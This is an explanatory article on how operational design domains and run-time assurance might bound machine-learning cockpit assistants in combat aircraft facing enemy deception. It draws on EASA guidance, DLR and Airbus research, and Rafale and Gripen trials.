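# Operational design domains for cockpit AI facing deliberate enemy deception

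## What an operational design domain is, and what a cockpit assistant does

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written set of conditions for which engineers design a machine-learning component and in which they show that it works. For a camera that helps an airliner find the runway, the ODD might cover light, weather, approach angle and image blur from vibration. Aviation took the term from self-driving cars, where a manufacturer may restrict automated driving to motorways in daylight. European civil regulators now want an ODD for machine-learning functions that affect safety.

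Combat aircraft have also begun to fly with learned software. A cockpit assistant is learned software that identifies threats or advises the pilot in a crewed combat aircraft. Operational design domains face a problem here that is mostly absent from civil aviation, because an enemy who discovers which conditions the software handles badly will try to create them. Natural conditions such as fog do not respond to the software's weaknesses in this way. Whether a written domain can still bound such an assistant is disputed, and the dispute is over details of what the domain is and how the software learns.

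### Fighters that have flown with learned software

In September 2026 Dassault Aviation (2026), the French maker of the Rafale fighter, announced that it had flown two new AI algorithms on the aircraft. It developed one itself and the other with the electronics company Thales. Satam (2026), in *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support*, reports that Dassault did not disclose what the algorithms do or how the tests were configured. The company describes a wider effort to put "controlled and supervised AI" into the cockpit to help the crew, and it considers both algorithms mature enough for future Rafale upgrades. According to ΠΤΗΣΗ's *Γαλλία — Δύο αλγόριθμοι τεχνητής νοημοσύνης πέταξαν με Rafale* (2026), neither algorithm has a contract or certification yet, and neither is in operational service. A major manufacturer therefore wants to field cockpit assistants and has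 flown algorithms that may be a step towards them, but it is not publicly known whether either algorithm identifies threats.

Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen E, has flown its own AI agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of an objective) on the fighter for about two years, with tasks such as area denial and battle damage assessment, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). On 28 May 2025 it also flew a Gripen E with Centaur, an agent from the defence company Helsing, in a series of trial engagements beyond visual range, where aircraft rely on radar and long-range missiles. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists on 30 October 2026 that Saab's own agents were ready for operational deployment. He attributed the remaining delay to the customer, saying the Swedish procurement agency and air force might need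 "months, or single digits of years" to absorb them. Saab, which is selling the agents, has published no error rates to support its judgement that they are ready.

Some of these agents control the aircraft rather than assist the pilot. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) describes trials in which the agent controlled the Gripen in combat beyond visual range. The uses Saab names include supporting the pilot in the cockpit and controlling an unmanned aircraft alongside crewed ones. The Gripen E's architecture separates mission software from flight-critical functions, which AIN gives as one reason Saab can field agents quickly. This separation should prevent a faulty agent from disrupting the software that keeps the aircraft flying, but it does not stop the agent from giving the pilot bad advice.

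Both companies work on fighters already in service. Shephard's *Rafale AI trials highlight shift towards operational fighter testbeds* describes this as a general pattern, in which developers mature the software on existing aircraft instead of waiting for the next generation, which is still some way off. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) of France, Germany and Spain no longer includes a joint crewed fighter. In the summer of 2026 Dassault's chief executive said that the French president and the German chancellor had agreed to stop it, and FW MAG's *Dassault’s summer pivot* reports that the company now hopes to fly a French demonstrator around 2031, if the government decides in time. When Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in 2022, they set 2035 as the target for entry into service.

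### An assistant that identifies radars

Dassault has kept its cockpit assistant's functions secret, so this section uses an invented but ordinary assistant as an example. A fighter carries receivers that pick up radio energy from sources around it, called emitters. The emitters that matter most to a pilot are radars, some of which search the sky while others guide missiles. The assistant uses the received pulses to identify the radar that sent them, then advises the pilot to continue or evade. Fighters have long identified radars by comparing what they measure with a threat library, which stores descriptions of known emitters and weapons. In this example, a learned model identifies them instead.

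A system that does this job has already flown. Dassault Aviation's *NAMIB, the New Electronic Warfare Payload Successfully Completes a Collaborative Flight* (2026) announces that in July 2026 Dassault and the company Harmattan AI flew a Rafale F4 together with a drone whose payload detects, identifies and locates emissions, particularly those of air defences. The example holds whether or not that payload uses a learned model to identify them.

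If the assistant mistakes a missile-guidance radar for a harmless one, the pilot flies on into the missile's range. If it makes the opposite mistake, the pilot turns away from the mission. An enemy who can cause this second error at will can therefore defend the target without firing.

### Training, generalisation and distribution

A model learns to recognise radars from labelled examples rather than from rules written by people, a procedure called supervised learning. Engineers collect recordings of pulses, and experts label each recording with the radar that sent it. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes the measurements of a pulse train (its radio frequency, the length of the pulses and the interval between them) and computes a score for each radar on a list. The radar with the highest score is its answer. A training program compares this answer with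 the label, computes a penalty for any mismatch, and adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the penalty. It repeats this over all the recordings many times.

A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its training recordings, so low penalties on them are weak evidence that it will answer correctly on new ones. Engineers measure that ability, called generalisation, on a test set of recordings that were not used in training.

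The conclusions engineers can draw from a test set depend on the distribution it comes from. A distribution describes how often each kind of input turns up, such as signals from a particular search radar at a given strength and against a given background. Engineers want to know a model's average penalty over everything a distribution P can produce. This is E[L(f(x), y)], where (x, y) is drawn from P and L(f(x), y) is the penalty when the model f answers f(x) to an input x whose true label is y. They can compute only the average over n test recordings. If those recordings are independent draws from P, the two averages are close. When the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap to at most √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, the limit is 1.6 percentage points, so a model that errs on 2% of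 its test set has a true error rate of at most 3.6%, at 99% confidence.

All of this holds only for P. Suppose the enemy switches on a radar that nobody has recorded, and it now produces a quarter of the signals the fighter meets. A model that can only choose from its list gets all of those signals wrong, so its accuracy falls from 98% to about 74%, even though the software has not changed. The test result was correct for P, but the signals no longer follow P. An input unlike the model's training data, such as a pulse train from the new radar, is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

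Saab uses another method, reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for their effects. Halldale reports millions of simulated flight hours. According to AIN, a new computing centre in Linköping lets Saab run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time its older equipment took to run it 1,200 times. The simulator determines the distribution of situations the agent trains on. A billion runs will explore those situations far more thoroughly than 1,200, and may turn up combinations the simulator's programmers never considered, but they cannot include a radar waveform that nobody put into the simulator.

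### EASA's two domains

Europe's most developed civil scheme for such software comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies civil aircraft and set out the scheme in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in 2024. To assure ordinary airborne software, engineers write down what it must do, then trace the code and tests back to those requirements. A learned model cannot be traced this way, because no part of it corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise this radar". *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) likewise attributes the older standards' insufficiency to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

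EASA's remedy is learning assurance, the planned and systematic activities by which a developer shows, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The learned component must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also generalise and be robust enough, and EASA wants that robustness "in all foreseeable conditions". Engineers can foresee nearly all the conditions that matter for a runway camera, but for a radar identifier they can foresee only those that an intelligence service has recorded or can guess at.

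The scheme has two domains because the learned component is part of a larger system. In the example, the system is the whole assistant, including its antennas, receivers and displays. It contains what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, made up of the learned model and the conventional items that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The operational domain (OD) defines the operating conditions for the whole system. The ODD defines the constituent's operating conditions through a finer set of parameters and ranges derived from the OD.

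The company seeking approval first defines the OD within a concept of operations, which also sets out who will use the system, for what tasks, and in which scenarios, including those where the system performs badly. For the radar identifier, the OD might cover flights up to 15,000 metres, over land and sea, in any weather, and in formations of up to four aircraft. An engineer could not use that description to decide which pulses to record.

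The ODD therefore includes the quantities that the model's inputs depend on. EASA's examples are the brightness, contrast and blur of a camera image, and the sensitivity and directionality of a microphone. Suppose the radar identifier's ODD allows radio frequencies from 2 to 18 gigahertz, up to a million pulses a second from all sources together, and a receiver temperature between −40 and +70 °C, and also sets ranges for pulse length and spacing. EASA asks the company to trace each of these parameters to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. The receiver's temperature, for instance, traces back to altitude and weather.

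An ODD range may be narrower than the OD range it comes from, which limits the design to conditions in which the model performs as required. In exceptional cases it may be wider, if data from beyond the OD improve the model. EASA also suggests that developers could stop refining the ODD once the model reaches its required performance. The ODD therefore guides training but also partly results from it. If the model fails in dense pulse traffic, the developer can build a better model or write a smaller ODD. In civil flying, a smaller ODD means the crew must do without the function in some conditions, such as heavy rain. In combat, it also gives the enemy a reason to create the conditions it excludes.

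The acceptable range of one parameter can depend on the value of another, and EASA provides for this in both domains. Suppose that the radar identifier's ODD admits pulses of 0.1 to 50 microseconds, and intervals of 10 to 5,000 microseconds from the start of one pulse to the start of the next. These ranges would allow a 50-microsecond pulse with a 10-microsecond interval, which no pulsed radar can transmit because each pulse would still be running when the next began. The developer excludes such combinations by requiring the pulse to be shorter than the interval. In general, the ODD is the set of points (x₁, …, xₙ) with aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every parameter, minus any points that such conditions exclude.

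Some conditions of this sort follow from geometry, such as the requirement that a pulse end before the next one starts. A developer might also add the condition that intervals below 100 microseconds occur only with certain frequencies, because every known enemy radar behaves that way. This second condition allows a narrower domain and a smaller data set, but it relies on behavior that the enemy can change.

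Once the ODD is written, the company must collect training, validation and test sets that represent it completely, and may fill gaps with synthetic data. Experts review whether the ODD's parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. During operation, the system must monitor whether it is still inside the ODD and detect OOD inputs. EASA's data requirements also include timeliness, the confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use. EASA expects developers to look for "model drift", in which the environment changes over time and no longer matches the data behind the model. A new enemy radar creates the same mismatch as soon as it is switched on.

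### What the rules cover, and whom they bind

EASA published Issue 2 in March 2024 as guidance ahead of formal rules. The guidance mainly covers supervised learning, includes some first objectives for unsupervised learning (which works without labels), and leaves out reinforcement learning. It assumes that the developer freezes the model before approval, so the model does not change in service. For now, EASA will accept only applications below the highest levels of criticality.

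It also sorts applications by how much authority the software has. At Level 1, the software informs or advises, and the human decides and acts. At Level 2, it can select and carry out actions while the human keeps full oversight and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, with a human monitoring from a distance or no human at all. Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2. An assistant that identifies a radar and recommends evading is at Level 1 because the pilot makes the decision, and it could be trained by supervised learning alone. This makes it close to the easiest military case for the civil scheme. A Gripen agent that flies the aircraft and was trained by reinforcement learning is at Level 2 or above, and Issue 2 does not cover that training method.

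Two further proposals would extend the scheme. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, of 10 November 2025, would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA (2026) lists it in a September 2026 paper for a conference of civil aviation directors. The second is a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, of 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) said when releasing the draft for comment that it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 applications. The consultation closed on 12 August, and EASA's September paper still called Issue 3 "proposed". These changes would move the civil scheme towards the kind of agent that Saab flies.

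EASA's guidance does not apply to fighters. It covers applications under the Basic Regulation, the EU law that gives EASA its powers, and that law excludes aircraft on military service. Each state regulates the airworthiness of its own military aircraft and can choose whether to adopt the common military requirements that European states have modelled on the civil ones. A national authority assessing a cockpit assistant can therefore borrow, alter or ignore the ODD, so the argument over whether it suits combat concerns a choice these authorities can still make.

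### The domain and the training data are different regions

Engineers can write an ODD before they have any recordings, but the training distribution is a property of the recordings they eventually get. They try to make the two match, and learning assurance consists largely of evidence that they have succeeded. In a simple picture, the ODD is a region within everything that could happen to the system, and what the model has learned is a smaller region within the ODD.

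The band between the edge of the ODD and the edge of the innermost region contains conditions that the developer has listed as acceptable but the model cannot handle. The outer edge of this band is a list of numbers, so anyone can check a measurement against it. Engineers can only estimate the inner edge by testing, because it is not written down and depends on the recordings, the model and the course of training. The nesting is an idealisation, since a model may have learned something about conditions that its developer left outside the ODD. With the ranges supposed above for the radar identifier, a condition can be inside or outside the ODD, and in either case the model may or may not be able to handle it.

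| Signal that the fighter receives | Inside the written ODD? | Like the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded search radar in its usual mode | Yes | Yes |
| An unrecorded radar at 9 gigahertz with ordinary pulses | Yes | No |
| A recorded radar, with the receiver at −50 °C, a temperature that the laboratory recordings include | No | Yes |
| An unrecorded radar amid three million pulses a second | No | No |

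The unrecorded radar at 9 gigahertz is troublesome because every parameter lies within its range. The radar therefore passes a check against the written ODD, and the model picks the nearest radar on its list. A developer could argue that the ODD should have named the radars it covers, but that would turn it into something like a threat library, which is hard to keep complete.

An enemy has three ways to exploit the differences between what the developer wrote in the ODD, what the model learned and what is true. The first is new emitters, which are new radars or hidden wartime settings of known radars (reserve modes). Their signals may fall inside the ODD but outside what the model has learned. The second is decoys, which send or reflect signals like those of something the assistant already knows. The input is then inside both the ODD and what the model has learned, but the assistant's conclusion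 is false. The third is new tactics, which use known radars in unfamiliar ways. For example, a missile battery can let a distant search radar do the tracking and switch on its own guidance radar only in the last seconds. The assistant then identifies every signal correctly but still advises the pilot to continue.

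## The case for writing the threat into the domain

An ODD that does not mention emitters, decoys and tactics can miss new ones, so the obvious remedy is to add them. Supporters of the civil method would treat the enemy as part of the environment. Radars have frequencies and pulse intervals, which air forces already store in threat libraries. The ODD could set a range for the number of decoys around a missile battery, just as it can for fog density. It could also set one for a tactic, such as how long a guidance radar transmits before the battery launches. Developers would then handle these parameters the way EASA asks them to handle weather and camera blur.

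The appeal of writing the threat into the ODD is practical. A military authority that drops the ODD must still decide when pilots may rely on the assistant, but without a written account of the conditions the developer tested. This position does not require a complete list of threats, and whether one is possible is a separate dispute. However, most of the engineering behind it comes from civil aviation and was developed without an enemy in mind.

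### Sorting the data

The 2023 paper *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* sorts the data that a learned aircraft function can meet by where each point falls relative to the function's domain. Kaakai, Adibhatla and their colleagues, who include engineers at Thales and Airbus, wrote it as groundwork for a standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing. In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2 of the Concept Paper), EASA tells developers to look for the same categories while they refine an ODD.

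The example is a learned function that works during take-off. Two parameters define its domain: speed, from Mach 0 to 0.4 (40% of the local speed of sound), and altitude, from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The developer has too little data from take-offs below sea level, so the learned model covers only altitudes of 0 feet and above. The software around the model must handle lower altitudes, for instance by switching to a conventional function.

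| Category | Where the point lies | Example at take-off | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | Shows that the model generalises; watches for drift |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet | Tests the model there; monitors extreme values |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner of the domain | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet | Tests the model there; adds data if they are scarce |
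| Infeasible corner case | At limits that cannot occur together | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where no runway exists | Leaves it out of the domain and the training data |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.5 at 5,000 feet | Keeps it from the model; switches to another function |
| Novelty | Inside the domain as written, but only because a parameter is missing | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air | Looks for the missing parameter |
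| Inlier | Inside the domain because of a processing error | 20,000 feet entered as 2,000 | Cross-checks against a different kind of input |

Some outliers result from mistakes in the domain rather than in the data. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 at take-off. If the developer overlooked them and set the domain's limit at Mach 0.4, operators will discover the mistake in service, and the developer can then raise the limit to Mach 0.5 and collect data for the added range. An air force could respond in the same way to a radar that appears at 19 gigahertz, just beyond the radar identifier's range.

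Novelties are harder to catch than outliers because they differ in a parameter the domain leaves out. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number there, and a domain that contains only Mach number and altitude cannot separate warm air from cold. In the example, the model gives the point at Mach 0.3 the response that would be right at Mach 0.225. Adding air temperature as a parameter fixes this. The unrecorded 9-gigahertz radar, which passes every range check, is also a novelty. If the developer adds a parameter that distinguishes it, such as how the frequency changes within each pulse, software may be able to catch the radar as an outlier.

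Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in operation may not detect novelties. If engineers knew which feature would identify a novelty, they would already have included it in the domain. Sometimes an output outside the model's permitted range reveals the problem, but this does not help with a radar identifier, because it always outputs a radar on its list.

The paper attributes gaps in a domain to errors in the requirements, poor data collection and lack of knowledge, and does not consider an enemy. An enemy would seek out those gaps, so novelties could be far more common in combat than their place in a civil scheme suggests.

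### From a concept of operations to a table

Kaakai and colleagues' categories help once the developer has a list of parameters. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has published a procedure for producing the list, in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. It has five steps:

1. Developers write the concept of operations.
2. They turn this into an OD, laid out as a table. Each row names an attribute, gives its values and marks them as included or excluded.
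3. They break the system down into functions and mark those that contain learned software.
4. For each learned constituent they go through the OD row by row, keep what matters, convert it into quantities that the sensors deliver, and add the sensors' own characteristics. The resulting ODD has extra columns for the source of each quantity and its statistical distribution.
5. They choose the model's inputs and architecture.

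Any attribute that nobody lists counts as having no effect on the system, and the developers have to validate that assumption.

The DLR team tried this on a research version of an airborne collision-avoidance system, in which neural networks compress very large tables of advice to pilots. The OD covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and aircraft that climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute. The network that advises pilots to climb or descend needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. If each moves towards the other's altitude at 5,000 feet a minute, they close 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds the OD allows, so the range for that difference becomes −10,000 to +10,000 feet.

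The finished ODD for this network has 16 attributes. An earlier ODD for the same kind of system, from the MLEAP project, had six and did not specify the type of aircraft, so its data set could have included helicopters. This is decent evidence that a systematic procedure finds parameters a quick list misses, which supporters of writing the threat into the ODD need to show.

In this case, the other aircraft cooperates by broadcasting its position, and the system accepts the broadcast as accurate. The team sets the error of satellite positioning to zero because only uncommon causes, such as solar storms, make it large at these heights, but near a war jamming is a common cause. The team also leaves the distribution column empty except for attributes with a single fixed value, because the other distributions depend on data that developers have not yet collected. This column would be the hardest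 to fill for a radar identifier, because the enemy decides how often each radar transmits.

The table also cannot express ranges that depend on one another. A fighter at 15,000 metres can receive signals from a ground radar about 500 kilometres away, but at 100 metres the horizon cuts this to about 40 kilometres. The fighter therefore receives far more signals at high altitude. The DLR format can list only one range of signal densities for all altitudes, so it allows the highest densities even at the lowest altitudes. The team names this as a limitation for future versions to fix.

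### The radar identifier's parameters

Applied to the radar identifier, the procedure might produce the following eight parameters. The ranges are illustrative.

| Parameter | Range | Data the developer needs | Does the enemy control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio frequency | 2–18 gigahertz | Recordings across the band | Yes |
| Pulse length | 0.1–50 microseconds | Recordings of each radar's settings | Yes |
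| Interval between pulses | 10–5,000 microseconds | Recordings with steady and varying intervals | Yes |
| Signal density | Up to a million pulses a second | Recordings combined to imitate crowded conditions | Partly; friendly and civil radars add to it |
| Elevation of the emitter as seen from the aircraft | −60° to +30° | Flights or simulations at many angles | Partly; the enemy places the radar and the pilot picks the route |
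| Decoys for each real radar | 0–5 | Decoy signals with labels | Yes |
| Time a guidance radar transmits before launch | At least 5 seconds | Observed or simulated engagements | Yes |
| Receiver temperature | −40 to +70 °C | Laboratory recordings | No |

The enemy fully controls five of the eight parameters and influences two more. Outsiders control some parameters in civil aviation too. The pilot of another aircraft decides how fast it climbs, for example, but that pilot also wants to avoid a collision.

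Writing these rows down means that the developer has to find or simulate decoy signals, and that an air force can see that nobody has tested the assistant against more than five decoys for each radar. The row on guidance radars makes explicit the assumption that a battery will switch on its guidance radar at least five seconds before launch. If a battery does so only three seconds before launch, the engagement is outside the domain. This doesn't make the pilot any safer, and the assistant cannot measure the interval until it has passed, but the authority at least knew about the assumption when it approved the assistant.

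Collecting the data is expensive. Dividing each of the eight ranges into five bands gives 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, and recording each one ten times would produce about 3.9 million recordings. Experts can rule out many combinations, and synthetic data can fill some of the gaps, but not those left by unknown radars.

### Drawing the domain from recordings

Instead of choosing ranges by hand, developers can let the recordings determine the domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, also from DLR, treat each recorded condition xᵢ as an anchor point and surround it with a bell-shaped function:

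αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

Here x is the condition to be judged, and the matrix Σᵢ sets the width of the bell along each parameter. The bells combine into one score between 0 and 1, called the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A condition scores 0.61 if it is one width from a single anchor, 0.85 if it is one width from two anchors, and 0.01 if it is three widths from a single anchor. It belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold ζ. To set ζ, the developers hold back some recordings and decide what share of valid future conditions they are willing to reject, such as 10%. If they have examples of conditions outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby bell curves until those examples score close to zero.

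This could help with the 9-gigahertz radar. A list of ranges describes a box that includes every gap between recorded radars, whereas the affinity is low in those gaps. In a test on collision-avoidance data, the team removed a region and measured what share of its points each method wrongly admitted. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data, admitted 55%. The new method admitted 4.2%, and 0.55% once the team supplied the region's points as examples to exclude.

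The method rejects many valid conditions. With the threshold set for a 10% budget, more than 99% of the test points it admitted belonged to the known domain. But it admitted only 59% of the valid points for vertical advice and 46% for horizontal advice, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. A radar identifier that gave no answer in half of all valid conditions would not be much use to a pilot.

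Christensen and colleagues did not have an enemy in mind either. The 10% budget holds only if future conditions come from the same source as the recordings, and they did not test what happens when conditions shift between development and operation. They also point out that their domain shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. An unrecorded radar whose measurements resemble those of a recorded one would still fall inside the domain.

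### EASA's objectives applied to military systems

Some authors have applied the civil method to military aircraft while taking an enemy into account. In *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Capdevila Llompart (2023) worked through EASA's objectives for a system that helps a tanker refuel another aircraft in flight. Neural networks use images from a camera on the tanker to identify the type of the receiving aircraft and find its fuel intake. The system then advises the operator which way to move the refuelling boom. Its ODD parameters include the angles of the boom, the distance to the intake, the time of day and the weather.

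Much of the civil method transferred. The thesis could define the users, the concept of operations, the requirements and the ODD parameters much as a civil applicant would, and it concludes that the civil guidelines are necessary but not sufficient. It found gaps in six areas:

- Military aircraft have such different roles that no single concept of operations suits them.
- Armed forces may accept more risk to complete a mission.
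- Enemies are more likely to attack the system.
- The law of armed conflict adds obligations.
- Data may be secret, and real data on an adversary's systems may not exist.
- Some aircraft carry mission operators as well as pilots, which changes how people work with the software.

The thesis proposes a STANAG (a NATO standardisation agreement) to fill these gaps. It would supplement EASA's objectives in the six areas and distinguish general avionics from mission systems and weapon systems. One of the thesis's proposals is to consider including adversarial scenarios in training data, which comes close to writing the threat into the domain. A common set of objectives would also help a manufacturer certify the same aircraft for civil and military authorities.

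Refuelling is an easy test, however, because the receiving aircraft is on the same side and deliberately holds still, and the air force can photograph its own fleet as often as it likes. Nobody built or trained the system, so the objectives on model performance were not tested. Capdevila Llompart also considered a missile warner that learns from infrared signatures, which would have been much closer to the radar identifier, but did not apply the objectives to it.

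*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, Airbus Defence and Space, 2025) applies the draft SAE and EUROCAE process to a harder case, a drone that recognises military targets in infrared images. The drone is a made-up example, but its requirements show what a written threat looks like. One requirement is that the model be robust against decoys that mimic real targets. Accordingly, decoys must appear in 10% of the images for training and for most of the tests, and in 40% of the images in a separate robustness test. Each image must be labelled to show whether it contains a decoy.

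Decoys therefore have a quota, as terrain and time of day do. Each quota applies to a data set as a whole. Snow must make up 20% of the images and night a third, but no quota requires a decoy to appear in snow at night. If the three were independent, 67 images in 10,000 would show a decoy in those conditions, but a developer could meet every quota with none. The quotas also set no requirement for the kinds of decoy. A developer could fix both defects with longer requirements, but would need more data to meet them.

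De Cacqueray and colleagues find the civil process "highly relevant" to military products but identify problems with applying it. A customer may keep operational details secret, so the developer writes the wrong ODD and tests against it. Enemy decoys and infrared jammers also make the ODD harder to define. The researchers recommend involving the customer in training, generating synthetic data, training and testing on deliberately misleading examples, and updating the model often. The draft standard may need changes to allow frequent updates.

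Their survey also covers official work. A group led by the European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in 2025, partly to lay a foundation for future defence standards, and the EU has funded a project on standards for collaborative air combat. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 reaffirms six principles, including reliability, but these are far more general than a table of parameters. The Airbus authors expect that EASA's specifications may not be enough for military certification, and that new standards may have to cover robustness in combat.

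### Whether new data close the gap

EASA's treatment of uncertainty gives a general reason to think a written domain will improve. EASA distinguishes randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to missing knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data do not cover the whole ODD, or when the ODD itself is incomplete. Developers can reduce it by adding suitable data, whereas some randomness always remains. EASA also asks developers to plan which data to record in service and to set thresholds for checking that their assumptions about the ODD still hold.

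An unrecorded radar is a problem of missing knowledge. If the air force records the radar and the developer retrains the model to include it, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 1,060 independent test recordings would be enough to measure the error rate on that radar to within five percentage points, at 99% confidence. Collecting that many is feasible, although a thousand pulse trains from one radar on one evening would not be independent.

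EASA makes this argument for civil aircraft, where a gap in the data usually stays filled once engineers have filled it. An enemy can reopen the gap by changing its radar's pulses. The new data may also be unsuitable, because adversaries can manipulate data that they expect others to use for training, as Capdevila Llompart notes. A radar could transmit misleading patterns whenever a reconnaissance aircraft is near, and if the enemy saves a radar mode for wartime, the air force cannot record it beforehand.

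Much therefore depends on whether the air force can update its system faster than the enemy can change its radars. If changing a radar means building new hardware, which takes years, and the air force can record and label the new signals, retrain the model and approve it within weeks, then missing knowledge shrinks much as EASA expects. If the enemy can change the pulses overnight in software and each approval takes months, the written domain's description of the threat will be out of date.

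## The case for bounding only what the enemy cannot change

An enemy can change a radar's pulses overnight but not the height a fighter loses in pulling out of a dive, so the domain has two parts. The authority certifies only the aircraft's physical behaviour, which includes its height above the ground, the forces on the pilot and the airspace it stays in. It accepts no safety claim that depends on which radars are transmitting. The air force keeps its own description of the threat and updates it as often as needed without reopening the certificate.

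Some flight testers already reason in a similar way. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022), a US Air Force colonel then directing operational testing of the F-35, sets out a flowchart for deciding whether a system is fit for flight testing. Testers who cannot predict what a complex system will do must decide whether they can bound its outputs "with physical certainty". If they can, they may fly it and calculate the risk from the bounds. Otherwise, they must redesign the system or the test. A learned function therefore does not have to be predictable before it flies, as long as its outputs can be bounded in this way.

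### How run-time assurance works

The usual way to impose such bounds is run-time assurance, in which simple verified software watches an unverified function and overrides it when necessary. The standards organisation ASTM describes the parts in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which it wrote mainly for drones but considers partly applicable to crewed aircraft. They work in this order:

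1. The unverified function proposes a command, such as a turn or a dive. It can be a learned agent or a human pilot.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data and passes on only the data it can vouch for.
3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's state with a threshold, which lies some way inside the real limit.
4. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor orders a switch to ignore the unverified function and take its commands from a fallback.
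5. The fallback flies a simple manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing. The monitor can return control once the aircraft is clear of the limit.

Engineers develop everything except the unverified learned function to ordinary aviation standards. The safety claim depends on the monitor, the switching rule, the fallback and the data they use. Because the switch can discard any command, the proof of safety holds no matter how the learned function chooses its commands.

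Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) conclude from this, in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that verification does not become harder as the learned function becomes more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when they change that function. An air force trying to keep up with enemy radars could therefore retrain a learned function within weeks without changing the safety case.

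The runtime monitor that EASA asks for checks whether inputs still match the ODD or the training data. The safety monitor instead checks quantities such as height, speed and dive angle, so it works equally well whether or not the assistant has encountered the radar on the ground before.

### The recoverable set

The monitor has to check whether the fallback could still save the aircraft, not just whether the aircraft is within its limits now. A diving aircraft can be above its minimum height but already too low to pull out.

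Let x be the aircraft's state, and let φ(x) ≥ 0 mean that it is within its limits. Let x_b(t; x) be the state t seconds after the fallback takes over from x. The recoverable set R contains every state from which the fallback reaches safety within T seconds without breaking a limit on the way:

R = { x : φ(x_b(t; x)) ≥ 0 for all t from 0 to T, and x_b(T; x) ∈ B }

B is a set of states in which the fallback can keep the aircraft indefinitely, such as level flight above the minimum height. The switching rule lets the learned function's commands through while x is inside R by some margin, and otherwise gives control to the fallback. The margin must be large enough that no command can carry the aircraft out of R before the monitor's next check, so the aircraft always has a way back to B.

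Suppose a learned agent flies a fighter at a constant 250 metres a second over flat ground, with a minimum height of 300 metres. The fallback needs one second to level the wings and start its pull. It then pulls at n = 5, which means that the lift is five times the aircraft's weight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use simplified equations of motion from which the height lost in the pull follows, for speed V, gravity g and dive angle γ:

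height lost = (V² / g) × ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1))

| Dive angle | Lost in the first second | Lost in the pull | Height at which the fallback takes over, with a 100-metre margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 125 m | 210 m | 735 m |
| 45° | 177 m | 450 m | 1,027 m |
| 60° | 217 m | 750 m | 1,367 m |

At 900 metres in a 60° dive, the aircraft is still 600 metres above its minimum and has broken no limit. But recovery takes 967 metres, so this fallback can no longer pull it out in time. A monitor that follows the switching rule would have taken over at 1,367 metres. In a 30° dive at 900 metres, it would leave the agent in control.

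### Aircraft that have used it

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it in the autumn of 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery did not depend on why the pilot had stopped flying, and it would not depend on why a learned agent had made a mistake.

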